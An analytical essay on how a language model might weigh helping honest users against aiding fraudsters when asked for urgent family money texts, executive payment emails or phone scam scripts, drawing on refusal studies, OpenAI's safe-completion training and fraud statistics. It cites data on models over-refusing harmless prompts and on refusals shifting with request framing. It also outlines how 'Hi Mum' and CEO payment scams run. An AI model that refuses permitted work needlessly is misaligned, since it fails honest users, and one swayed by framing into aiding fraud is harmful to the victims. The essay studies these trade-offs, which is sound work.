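Doctors use the same arithmetic to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Treating a healthy patient is like refusing an honest user, and leaving a sick one untreated is like helping a fraudster. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit the original version to Pauker and Kassirer. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) note in *Decision curve analysis revisited* that the threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, which is easier to estimate than how bad either is alone. They add that this ratio is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

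The ratio also shows whether a policy matches the beliefs behind it. A 5% threshold implies that helping a fraudster is 19 times as bad as refusing an honest user. Someone who would refuse request A when only one sender in 1,000 is a fraudster must think helping the fraudster is at least 999 times as bad.

### How the three requests move

Cues change the probability of fraud, and uplift changes the threshold. All numbers in this table are illustrative. The probabilities for request A come from the earlier calculations for secrecy and for an instruction not to call.

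| Request | Probability of fraud | B | H | Threshold | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as it stands | 0.1% | $5 | $95 | 5% | Help |
| A, asking the parent to keep it secret | 4% | $5 | $95 | 5% | Help, narrowly |
| A, with secrecy and an instruction not to call | 14% | $5 | $95 | 5% | Refuse |
| B as it stands | 1% | $5 | $245 | 2% | Help |
| B, with details about the clerk that the model looks up | 1% | $5 | $995 | 0.5% | Refuse |
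| B, in the names of five unrelated chief executives | 30% | $5 | $245 | 2% | Refuse |
| C as a short scene | 3% | $10 | $90 | 10% | Help |
| C, with a reply to every objection | 3% | $10 | $490 | 2% | Refuse |
| The same long script, on a training product that checks its customers | 0.1% | $10 | $490 | 2% | Help |

The long version of request C crosses the line because its extra replies would help a real caller more. Nothing suggests that its sender is less honest than the sender of the short scene.

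The table oversimplifies by keeping B constant when the cues change. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the classic model assumes the probability and the stakes are independent, and with fraud they often aren't. People who ask a parent or sister for secrecy include more fraudsters than usual, but may also include more people like the woman who has left a violent partner. If one in twenty of the honest senders is in her position and would lose $200 from a refusal, the average B rises from $5 to $14.75 and the threshold from 5% to about 13%. B and H should therefore describe the people who send that particular version of the request.

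A well-chosen threshold also can't make up for poor judgement about who is asking. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 post by the AI security company Irregular, accepts that any policy will turn away some honest users and help some attackers, but argues that a more accurate policy can reduce both errors. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) supports this, reporting almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Llama-3-8B's extra refusals apparently didn't make it safer than Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.3% of the harmful ones, while Qwen refused 0.8% and complied with 0.2%.

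Cui and colleagues found a strong correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. The newer result may be weaker partly because several models complied with hardly any harmful prompts, which leaves little variation to explain. Still, Qwen's figures show that a low rate of one error doesn't require a high rate of the other.

### Judging the content instead of the intent

The base rate is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Linder and colleagues offer a way to decide on hacking requests without estimating it directly. They rate a request on five properties and ignore what the user says it is for:

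- **Offensive action contribution** is how much of a complete attack the answer would carry out.
- **Offensive risk** is how much harm the attack could do, given its scale, how reversible it is and how likely somebody is to detect it.
- **Technical complexity** is the level of expertise in the answer.
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve somebody's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often honest people make such a request.

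Security experts developed the list of properties by rating sample requests and then looking for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers. Each time they found such a pair, they added a property or redefined one.

A provider then chooses which combinations of ratings to allow. Linder and colleagues give three example policies without recommending any of them. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. A model following it would refuse to review a company's domain-name settings because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though they rated the job as contributing almost nothing to an attack.

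The five properties include much of the same information as the break-even rule. Contribution, complexity and risk together give an estimate of H, while defensive benefit and legitimate frequency give the total benefit to honest users. The properties omit the number of attackers. Linder and colleagues suggest adding the frequency of illegitimate use later, and acknowledge that the ratio of the two frequencies may matter more than legitimate frequency alone. I think the ratio clearly matters more for fraud. A request that 10,000 honest people send each day may be safe to grant if ten fraudsters also send it, but not if 5,000 do.

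They also add up the defensive benefit over all users but assess the harm one request at a time. They reason that a small number of capable attackers cause most of the damage in hacking. Message fraud needs much less skill, and losses of £800 add up across victims just as the minutes saved add up across students. A policy for requests A and B should therefore add up both the harm and the benefit across all users.

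### From code to persuasion

In hacking, the content of a request shows how far it goes towards an attack, because each step involves different work and so is worded differently. Linder and colleagues illustrate this with a series of requests about one codebase. Checking it for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, looking for security flaws contributes a little, and writing code to exploit the flaws contributes a lot. Finding vulnerable targets and running the code against them amounts to nearly the whole attack.

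Saebo and colleagues turn this idea into a four-point score for how much work remains to turn a demonstration of a flaw into a full attack. A provider can set its cut-off to match the risk it accepts. To test the score, they gave two models working demonstrations and asked them to build full attacks. At the highest level, the demonstration raised one model's successes from 15 of 27 tasks to 26. At the lowest level, neither model succeeded even with a demonstration. Scoring still took judgement. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed 82.4% of the time on which side of the main cut-off a task fell.

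A short message has no comparable stages. Request A's text is finished as soon as the model writes it, and a fraudster only has to change the name. On a scale of how little work remains, it would score close to the maximum, but so would every clear request for money, including the student's. The fraudster's other work, such as finding targets and arranging a way to collect the money, doesn't appear in the text.

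The framework can still be useful for messages if its properties change somewhat. Contribution should cover the work around the text, such as researching a target, writing a version for each of 1,000 recipients or answering them live. Labour saved should replace technical complexity, because writing simple messages takes no expertise, even in large numbers. Ordinary usefulness should replace defensive benefit, which is too narrow to count the value of a student's text about rent. Legitimate frequency also works well for messages, and a provider can count real requests, which is better evidence than expert opinion.

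Ignoring stated intent transfers less well from code to messages. A false purpose doesn't change the technical work in a coding request, so a provider loses little by disregarding it. When the request is for a message to one person, the stated purpose and the surrounding conversation may be most of the evidence the provider has.

A model that relies on how a request is framed is easy to manipulate. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write deliberately fallacious arguments, reports that refusals depended much more on the framing of the request than on the claim being argued. Average refusal rates for the 80 claims ranged only from 19% to 30%. Changing the framing raised Claude Opus 4.7's refusals by up to 48 percentage points, while another framing kept refusals at or below 0.6% for every model. Because a fraudster can choose the framing, a model should let it affect a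 close decision about one message, but should not let it justify help whose expected harm across everyone who asks far outweighs the benefit.

### When nobody knows the base rate

No published figure gives the share of fraudsters among people who send request A, B or C. The rule can still settle some cases, because applying it only requires knowing whether that share is above or below the threshold. With the illustrative stakes for request A, helping is better whether one sender in 10,000 or one in 50 is a fraudster. For the long version of request C, a plausible range of 1% to 10% includes the 2% threshold, so the rule doesn't settle whether to help.

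Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that ranges are always helpful. US regulators use break-even analysis when they can't reliably estimate a rule's benefits, and he argues that in those cases they may not be able to set good upper and lower limits either. He also warns that the method's simplicity can make the limits look more reliable than they are, and that people tend to dismiss unlikely disasters.

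This last danger applies to H as well as p. Suppose 99 fraudsters in 100 gain nothing from the text, but the other uses it to take an extra $9,500 from a pensioner. The average harm is $95 per fraudster, but anyone who pictured a typical fraudster would estimate it at zero.

The base rate also depends on the policy. If other providers start refusing request A, fraudsters will move to the one that still helps. Suppose 60 of them join the 20 already among its 1,000 senders. The base rate rises to about 7.5%, and a policy that was right before now does more harm than good. Some honest users would move too, so the rate would rise less. A provider therefore has to keep estimating p after choosing a policy, and should distrust any estimate from before its model became known for helping.

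### When the loss falls on somebody else

The comparison with medicine fails because the risks here fall on different people. A patient faces both the harm of needless treatment and that of an untreated disease, and can say how much each matters. With request A, the student gains from a permissive policy, while a stranger's parent, who had no say in it, may lose £800.

In the example with 20 fraudsters, two people lose $950 each so that 980 others can gain $5 each. The total favours helping, but many people would reject a direct proposal to take $950 from each of two parents and share out a larger sum in small amounts. Victims may also be old or poor, and the dollar figure understates how much losing $950 harms somebody living on a small pension.

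One answer is to give the victims' losses extra weight. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a similar factor to the medical model, letting a patient weigh the harms of treatment more or less heavily than those of the disease. Tripling H to $285 would lower the threshold for request A from 5% to about 1.7%. The language model would still write the plain version, where the illustrative probability of fraud is 0.1%, but would now refuse the version that asks for secrecy. Askell and colleagues list consent and the vulnerability of the people involved among the factors Claude should consider, but don't say how much either should count.

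Another answer is that recipients also benefit. A parent whose child has really lost a phone is better off with a clear message, and a company is better off when its executives can write to the accounts department quickly. Many people might accept a small risk of fraud in return, as they do when they use email or instant bank transfers. But a fraudster's list will also include people with no student children, who take on the risk without benefiting.

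### Whether helping a wrong can be offset at all

A more basic objection is that helping somebody steal is wrong, and convenience for other people can't make up for it. The break-even rule already reflects part of this objection, because it leaves out the fraudster's gain. If that gain counted equally, a theft of £800 would be a transfer with no net loss.

The objection is most persuasive when the user has declared a fraudulent purpose. The rule usually favors refusal there too, since p is close to 1. They differ only if the help is worthless to the fraudster, because H is then zero and the rule gives no reason to refuse. OpenAI's example of the bomb's volume is such a case, and OpenAI still wants the model to refuse, so it does not rely on netting alone. Anthropic does not either, since Askell and colleagues write that when a request is worded to seek something clearly harmful, providing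 it without hesitation would be out of character for Claude, even if the user could find it elsewhere.

When the purpose is unknown, the objection would rule out too many legitimate requests. A model that must never contribute to a theft couldn't write request A if even one sender in a million were a fraudster, and it couldn't translate a letter or tidy up an invoice either. Phone companies and banks know that some of their customers are thieves, but few people think that makes it wrong for them to connect calls or transfer money. The benefit can also be more than convenience, since the woman who needs money from her sister tonight may have as much at stake as a fraudster's victim.

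The objection is harder to dismiss when most senders are probably fraudsters. If B were $20 and H were $10, the threshold would be 67%, so the rule would have a model help a group in which six out of ten people were fraudsters. Askell and colleagues accept such a result for some tasks. Someone who rejects it could add a limit, so that the model refuses whenever fraud is the likelier explanation, regardless of total harm and benefit. With the stakes assumed for requests A, B and C, that limit would never change the answer, because every threshold in the table is 10% or lower. It would matter only for text that barely helps a fraudster, where refusing protects victims least.

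## Choosing between full help, partial help, a question and a refusal

Besides writing the text or refusing, a model can add something to the text, ask for a missing detail, or explain how a fraud works without writing a script for one. The break-even rule extends to these answers. The model works out the average effect, (1 − p)B − pH, for each one and picks the answer with the highest value.

The long version of request C asks for a script with a reply to every objection. In the earlier illustrative figures, 3% of its senders are fraudsters, and the script is worth $10 to an honest sender but adds $490 of harm per fraudster. Writing it therefore loses $5 per request on average, while refusing gains and loses nothing. If an explanation of how such calls work, with a few sample lines, is worth $6 to an honest sender but adds only $40 of harm per fraudster, providing it gains about $4.60 per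 request on average, which is better than either writing the full script or refusing.

### The text as asked

Writing the message is appropriate when fraud is unlikely and the text adds little to what a fraudster could do alone, as with the plain versions of A and B. Honest senders get the help they asked for, though a few fraudsters also save a minute or two.

Helping is the wrong choice when the model has missed a sign of misuse, and the model can't take the text back. This matters less than it seems for a single generic message, because most of what helps an attacker comes from later requests. The model can therefore write the first message and still stop when the user asks for a list of strangers' names to put in it.

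### A way for the recipient to check

The model can also write the message and include a verification step that an honest sender would welcome. In a text telling a parent about a new phone number, it might suggest that the parent call a sibling first to check. In a payment email, it might ask the clerk to confirm the bank details with the supplier, using the number already on file.

The check has to go through a channel the recipient already trusts. Inviting the recipient to call the new number would help a fraudster, who would answer the call.

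A fraudster can delete the line in seconds, so it hardly lowers H. It mostly helps honest senders and the people they write to, because a parent who has read about this scam can check and then pay without worrying. Some honest senders can't offer a check, though. The woman who has left a violent partner may not want her sister phoning relatives. The model should point out the line and let the user remove it, without treating the removal as strong evidence of anything.

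### Questions about purpose and questions about facts

People disagree most about whether the model should ask a question before it helps. OpenAI forbids its models from asking about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, while Anthropic has no such rule.

The case against asking is that a fraudster will lie. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people send request A, one of them is a fraudster, and answering the question takes 20 seconds. The 999 honest people would spend about five and a half hours in total answering a question that implies they may be thieves, and the fraudster would still give a false answer.

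If a model asks about purpose, a fraudster learns to claim a harmless one, and the lie would probably work. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave nine models innocent-looking questions, such as how to recover deleted messages from a phone, with a harmless motive, a harmful one or none. The models often complied when the motive was harmless and used various kinds of refusal when it was harmful.

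Asking about purpose can still help. Some honest users don't think to explain themselves, and the simulated users in *Useless but Safe?* got much more help once they did. Even a false answer gives the model something to compare with later requests. For request C, a film scene and a training exercise need different dialogue, so asking which one the user wants helps the model write it as well as judge intent.

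Questions about ordinary facts avoid most of the objections. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants a Valentine's card for her husband. The model should ask about the tone and any special memories, because a generic card wouldn't be much use. But when a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should assume they mean Rochester, New York, state that assumption, and answer. OpenAI wants models to weigh the consequences of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of a question, and usually to attempt the task while asking.

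For request A, that means writing the text immediately with a gap for the name, and asking what the student calls the parent and when the rent is due. The student can answer easily. Someone working through a list of phone numbers may reply that the message has to suit anybody, which doesn't fit a text to one's own parent. If 1 in 1,000 users making this request were fraudsters, and 50% of fraudsters but only 0.1% of honest users replied like that, the reply would raise the probability of fraud from 0.1% to about 33%. These numbers are illustrative, but the reply is informative because the user doesn't realize that it reveals anything.

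Asking for factual details won't catch every fraudster. One who has researched a family will know the name, and anyone can invent a due date. The method also stops working if models ask for facts that the message doesn't need, because users would soon recognise the test and honest ones would have to give up private details to pass it. A factual question is worth asking when the answer would improve the message, and any evidence about intent is a bonus.

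Neither Zheng and colleagues nor the other user study discussed below tested questions of either kind, so the dispute rests on argument for now.

### An explanation in place of a script

Explaining a fraud is a better choice than scripting it when an honest user mainly needs to understand how it works and a fraudster would mainly need the wording. The model can describe the stages of a fake IT support call, explain why each one works, quote a line or two and point out when an employee should hang up. Someone preparing a talk for staff may prefer this to a script.

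A screenwriter needs dialogue, not just an outline of the scene, and so does a trainer who wants to rehearse a call with colleagues. If the model only explains to these users how the deception works, it is partially refusing their request and should tell them so.

If a model annotates a complete social engineering script, a fraudster can delete the notes and use the rest. The model should therefore consider whether the text would work on a real call without the notes. It can avoid the problem by annotating only fragments, or by writing an example in which the employee notices the trick early.

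### A refusal with an alternative

Refusal is appropriate when the user has said the text is for a fraud, or when the probable harm of every version of the text outweighs its benefit. Offering an alternative with the refusal helps honest users the model has misjudged, such as an assistant who could send request B's email in their own name.

Models already offer alternatives fairly often when they refuse. Li and colleagues found that in 39% of refusals of harmful prompts, the model carried out a safer alternative, and in 55% it offered another topic or other help without providing it. They didn't measure whether the alternatives were any good. An offer to discuss online safety doesn't help a student who has rent due, and it takes longer to read than a plain no. Only 4% of all responses delivered part of what the user had asked for.

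How developers train models to refuse also affects how often the models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* describes an experiment with training examples that pair a refusal sentence with an explanation. Replacing one stock sentence with 15 differently worded ones made the trained models more willing to answer harmless questions that sound harmful. Training on the explanation alone worked even better.

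### How safe-completion training works

In August 2025, OpenAI published a method for training models to give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) calls these answers safe completions, meaning they help as much as the safety policy allows.

OpenAI previously trained its models to decide whether a prompt was safe, and then to comply fully or refuse outright. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two questions that ask for the same figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounds more sinister. The model was reacting to the wording, even though the same answer would be dangerous in either case.

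The new method has two stages. The first teaches the model by example:

1. OpenAI takes a prompt from a category such as illicit behaviour and attaches the written policy for that category.
2. A reasoning model consults the policy and chooses between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. It then writes the answer.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, judges the answers, and OpenAI discards the unsafe ones.
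4. OpenAI trains the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers, but with the policy removed from the prompt. The model has to learn to recall and apply the policy itself.

The older method used most of these steps, but allowed only compliance or refusal in step 2.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

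r = h × s

An answer can help directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives or a clear reason for refusing. Suppose, for illustration, that a full script for a pretexting call scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and an explanation of how the call works scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.1 for the script, 0.1 for the refusal and 0.6 for the explanation. Adding them instead would give the script and the refusal 1.1 each, so usefulness could offset danger. Multiplying prevents this because an answer with a safety score of zero gets zero overall.

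OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The test used to be whether the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. A model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should still refuse when the user declares an intent to do harm.

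### What the training achieved

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The models in one pair differed only in their safety training, while those in the other, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. A reasoning model graded the answers.

On dual-use prompts, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3. The controlled comparison also showed an improvement on these prompts, which is better evidence that the training itself helped. Safety on benign and malicious prompts stayed about the same overall. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts. It rose by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious prompts, where the older approach mostly produced bare refusals.

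The unsafe answers that remained were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI then had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them the policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe and 87% of the old one's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, with the rest tied.

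In the controlled pair, however, the new training made the model slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the category closest to fraud. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. They don't report fraud separately, and OpenAI was testing its own method, so we don't know how much, if at all, the training helps with requests like A, B and C.

The method works for request C, where an answer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more detailed, so the model can stop partway. It suits requests A and B less well, because a general overview of how to ask a parent for rent is useless to the student, and the finished text is only three sentences long. A score for the output also can't separate the student from the fraudster when both should get the same words. For short messages, the model still has to decide whether to write the text.

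Researchers have since looked for other alternatives to bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal and steers the model towards adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. That response suits a user who has declared a fraudulent purpose better than it suits the trainer.

### What users think of partial answers and refusals

Zheng and colleagues also measured how people react to these answers. They gave each of 480 Americans eight questions to ask a chatbot, and asked them to imagine a harmless motive for four and a harmful motive for the other four. The participants rated the prepared responses on seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 ratings.

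Full answers scored 5.38 for helpfulness, 5.52 for satisfaction, 5.35 for transparency and 2.30 for frustration. The table shows how much each of the other responses changed those scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with related information | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
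| Partial answer | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial answers had less than half the negative effect of bare refusals on all of these measures. Motive made almost no difference to the ratings, and people who imagined a harmful purpose still preferred full answers. They also disliked refusals more than people who imagined a harmless purpose did, so a complaint about a refusal isn't evidence that the user is honest.

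Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should use partial answers more, but the partial answers they tested were deliberately vague and contained no sign that the chatbot was withholding anything. Participants still rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, presumably because they couldn't see what was missing. Participants also didn't have to use the answers, so they could be content with vague advice about recovering deleted messages. Someone with a broken phone would find out that the advice doesn't work.

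A later study gives another reason to distrust satisfaction scores. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with a mixture of correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. If people prefer false answers to refusals, their satisfaction with a vague answer doesn't prove that it helped them.

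Nahar and colleagues also tested whether explaining refusals helps. When the system refused 2 of the 18 questions, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused 4, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. All of these refusals were for lack of reliable information, and a student refused on suspicion of fraud might react worse to the reason than to the refusal. Still, the result suggests that better wording can't make up for refusing too often.

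### Saying what is missing

Honest users need to know when an answer is incomplete so that they can fill the gap themselves or go elsewhere. For example, an executive could add the missing deadline to the email in request B.

OpenAI applies a similar principle when a model's instructions limit its answer. If a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give kilometres. Giving kilometres without comment counts as misleading the user. OpenAI also prefers refusing to misleading by omission. It makes an exception for some dangerous information, where even a refusal could confirm a guess, but a payment email contains no such information.

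A model that gives partial help can tell the user what kind of material it left out without supplying it. For example, it might say that it wrote the opening of the call but left out replies to objections. This tells a fraudster what to look for next, but a fraudster would have noticed the gap anyway as soon as an employee objected. An honest trainer, who might never have made a real call, learns what the script is missing.

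### Why a disclaimer protects nobody

Adding a warning that the full script for request C is for training only does not protect the employee who gets the call, because a fraudster can leave out the warning and use the script. OpenAI makes the same judgement in an example about a recruitment pamphlet for ISIS: "Content is disallowed, even with a disclaimer."

Disclaimers can work when the person reading the answer is the person at risk. For example, someone who asks about dizziness may see a doctor because the model suggested it. In a fraud, the person at risk is the target, who never sees the conversation or any disclaimer in it.

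A user can delete a line telling the parent to check with a sibling as easily as a warning addressed to them. But the line is part of the message, so the parent sees it whenever an honest sender leaves it in. The parent never sees the warning, which also makes an innocent user feel suspected. The warning doesn't make an unsafe script safer, and it is unnecessary if the script is safe enough to write.

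## Answering requests for urgent family messages and executive payment emails

A parent who gets request A's text can expose the fraud by phoning their child, and an accounts clerk who gets request B's email can do the same by phoning the chief executive. Both frauds work only if nobody makes that call, so a good answer to either request depends less on how persuasive the message is than on whether it leaves the recipient free to check who sent it.

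### How the "new number" scam runs

In Britain the scam usually starts with a text or WhatsApp message that greets the recipient as Mum or Dad. The Independent reports that the sender says they have lost their phone and can't get into their bank account, and eventually asks for money or help with the rent. The lost phone gives the parent a reason not to try the old number. The bank problem explains why the sender can't pay and, presumably, why the money has to go to an account the parent doesn't recognise. The fraudster doesn't need to know the child's name, because a parent who believes the message may well use it in the reply.

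Americans often get the same fraud by phone. The caller claims to be a grandson in trouble, or a lawyer, police officer or doctor who is helping him. According to the FTC, the caller may have found the family's names on social media or in a relative's hacked email, and sometimes guesses them. Some callers clone the relative's voice from a short recording. The caller then demands a wire transfer, cryptocurrency, a payment through an app or the numbers from a gift card, all of which are hard to reverse. The FTC (2025) told Congress that in 2024, older Americans reported gift cards more often than any other payment method for scams impersonating family and friends.

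Official figures for family impersonation scams are incomplete. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) sorts payments that fraudsters trick people into making into eight types, none of which is family impersonation. According to The Independent, victims reported losses totalling £226,744 to Action Fraud, the national reporting service, between 2023 and 2025. The true total is almost certainly far higher. Santander (2026) received £160,000 in claims for "Hi Dad" scams in the first half of 2026, and Virgin Money (2026) cites research in which 35% of British consumers had received a "Hi Mum" or "Hi Dad" message.

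Most victims probably never report the loss. The FTC cites a study that compared the victims in nine of its fraud cases with the complaints on file. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, about 2% of victims had complained. At that rate, Action Fraud's total would imply losses of about £11 million, though a rate from American consumer fraud may not apply to British text message scams.

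The larger American totals cover much more than this scam. The FTC (2026) says people reported losing $3.5 billion in 2025 to impostors of every kind, including fake banks and businesses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a relative seems to be in trouble, at over $5 million. That number appears in a chapter on AI, so it may cover only cases in which victims suspected a cloned voice.

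### Five versions of request A

Each version in this table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| What the user asks for | Best answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A text from Tom to his mum about his new number and £800 for rent due today | Write it and suggest a way for her to check | It is an ordinary message, and the user has already supplied its content |
| The same text with blanks for the names | Write it with the blanks | Many people leave names out for privacy |
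| A line telling the parent not to phone | Write that the sender can't talk now, and add another way to check | The bare instruction would block the parent's best defence |
| A version to send to 200 numbers | Refuse | Nobody has 200 parents |
| The user says the recipients are strangers | Refuse, and don't edit the earlier drafts either | The user has declared a fraud |

A blank name shouldn't change the answer. It suits a fraudster, who needs a text that fits any family, but it saves only a few seconds of editing, and a careful student might also leave the name blank.

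The line about not phoning is the difficult case. A student might be in a lecture, have a broken microphone, or feel too embarrassed to talk. The woman who has left a violent partner may not be able to take a call safely. But an FTC alert advises people to contact the relative even if the caller says not to, because that call exposes the scam. With the earlier illustrative numbers, this instruction raises the probability of fraud from 0.1% to just under 5%, which is about the break-even point for request A.

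The model can usually avoid the dilemma by changing the line. It can write that the sender can't talk until six and suggest that the parent call a sibling in the meantime. The FTC also recommends asking a question that only the real person could answer, and a sender who can't take calls can invite such a question. The woman might ask her sister to test her on something from their childhood that neither of them has ever posted online. A fraudster wouldn't want that sentence in the message, because the sister might ask a question.

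If a user rejects every way for the parent to verify the request, the model should offer the plain message without the instruction not to phone. If the user also wants the parent to keep the request secret, fraud is likely enough that the model should refuse that version, though it can still offer one that includes a way to verify the request.

The user with 200 contacts might only want to tell them about a new number, which is common and reasonable, so the model can write the announcement without the request for money. A fraudster could send the announcement first and ask for money later, but the model would have another chance to refuse when asked to write the second message.

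A user can also reveal a fraud indirectly, for instance by asking what to say when the parent replies, "Which one of you is this?" A real son would know the answer, so the model should treat that question much like an admission.

### What an honest text to a parent should contain

In a good text, the sender says who they are, what happened to the phone, how much the rent is and when it is due. The sender also asks the parent to pay into an account the parent has used before, if there is one, because this protects the money even if the parent checks nothing else.

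It also needs a check that doesn't depend on the new number. Santander and Virgin Money tell customers to phone a number they already have, and *Impersonation scams*, from the British banking campaign Take Five, advises speaking to the relative directly before sending money. If the real child answers the old number and knows nothing about the rent, the parent will know the message is fraudulent.

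This advice works less well for a student whose phone really is broken. If the parent calls the old number and nobody answers, the parent still can't tell whether the message is real, since a child who still has the phone may have missed the call. The text should therefore name somebody else the parent can reach, such as a sister or a housemate whose number the parent already has. The FTC suggests the same fallback for people who can't reach the relative.

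One short sentence of explanation is enough, because a student won't send a text that reads like a bank leaflet and would probably delete anything longer.

### How executive payment fraud runs

In what UK Finance calls a CEO scam, the criminal either gets into the company's email system or uses software to make an email appear to come from the chief executive. The email typically asks someone in the finance team to change payment details or make an urgent payment to a new account. A criminal who has taken over the real mailbox can write from the correct address, imitate old emails, and intercept any reply that asks whether the request is genuine.

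In an invoice or mandate scam, the victim already intends to pay a supplier. The criminal poses as that supplier, often after intercepting emails about the payment, and sends different bank details.

Most of the money that Americans lose to business email compromise goes by wire transfer, according to FBI data reported by CyberScoop (2026). Criminals can then quickly move it to other accounts. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received wire instructions for over $1.3 million that seemed to come from the title company. The FBI found that the owner of the receiving account was also a scam victim and had instructions to send $1 million to an account in Hong Kong. The account owner may not have known that the criminals had recruited them as a money mule.

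The table compares official figures for 2025.

| Category | Cases | Losses | Change in losses since 2024 | Returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise (FBI) | 24,768 complaints | $3.05 billion | +10% | No comparable figure |
| Invoice and mandate scams (UK Finance) | 2,305 | £41.3 million | −4% | 48% |
| CEO scams (UK Finance) | 197 | £5.6 million | −53% | 20% |

The American and British numbers measure different things. The FBI counts complaints, including those about fake suppliers, lawyers and title companies. UK Finance counts only cases in which a customer of one of its members lost money. CEO scams made up less than 1% of the payment scams in its data, but their average loss, just over £28,000, was the highest of the eight types. The FBI's figures average about $123,000 per complaint.

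British losses to CEO scams fell by half in one year, even though any fraudster could have used a chatbot to write the emails. UK Finance credits the banks' investment in prevention and their efforts to educate customers. There were only 197 cases, so a few unusually large ones in 2024 could also explain part of the fall.

AI appears in only 135 complaints to the FBI about business email compromise. Those complaints account for about $30 million in losses, or 1% of total losses. The true share is probably higher, because an accounts clerk can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote an email.

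### Five versions of request B

Here too, each version keeps the earlier changes.

1. A chief executive wants an email telling accounts to pay a regular supplier's invoice today. The model should write it. A good email gives the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the reason for the hurry, and asks the clerk to put the payment through the normal approval route. If the user has supplied none of these details, as in the original request B, the model can leave gaps and ask for them. The clerk needs them to match the invoice to an order.

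2. The invoice has new bank details. The model should still write the email, but include a request that the clerk confirm the details with the supplier before paying, using the phone number already on file. Suppliers do change banks. But the destination of the money matters more than anything else in the email. If the clerk pays the account already on file, even a forged email only gets the real supplier paid.

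3. The user also wants the clerk to skip the second approval. The model should leave that instruction out and offer to write to the second approver, or to a deputy, asking for a decision within the hour. This would help the finance director whose second approver is in hospital, provided the company has somebody who can stand in.

4. The email must also tell the clerk not to contact the chief executive or the supplier. The model should refuse, because the clerk would have nothing left to rely on except suspicion. Somebody working on a confidential takeover might have a real need for secrecy, so the model can offer a message to the company's lawyer or finance director asking how to make the payment confidentially.

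5. The user mentions that the chief executive doesn't know about the email. The model should refuse to write or improve any version in the chief executive's name.

The third answer will sometimes hurt an honest company. A small firm may have no deputy, and its supplier may stop deliveries that night. If the bank details haven't changed, the danger is much smaller, and the model could reasonably draft an open request for an exception, addressed to the clerk with the second approver copied in. If the bank details are new, the firm is better off paying late, though a director who disagrees can still write the sentence without the model's help.

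### When an assistant makes the request

Executives' assistants write emails like request B as part of their jobs. A model that refused to draft in anyone else's name could not help them with this work. If an assistant says the chief executive has asked for the email, the model should write it on the same terms as it would for the chief executive.

The model can also suggest that the assistant send the email in their own name, say that the chief executive has asked for the payment, and copy her in. That email would be true, and it would give the clerk two people to ask and a real chief executive the chance to object. If the assistant would rather send it from the chief executive's account, the model can prepare a draft for her to read first.

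An executive's assistant who asks a model for a payment email may himself be deceived by a fraudster. Suppose he receives an email from his boss's address saying that she is about to board a flight and needs accounts to pay an invoice before she lands. He believes it and asks the model to turn it into a proper request, but the email may have come from someone who has taken over her mailbox. The accounts clerk would then get the request from a colleague she knows, which makes it more convincing than anything the fraudster could have sent her directly.

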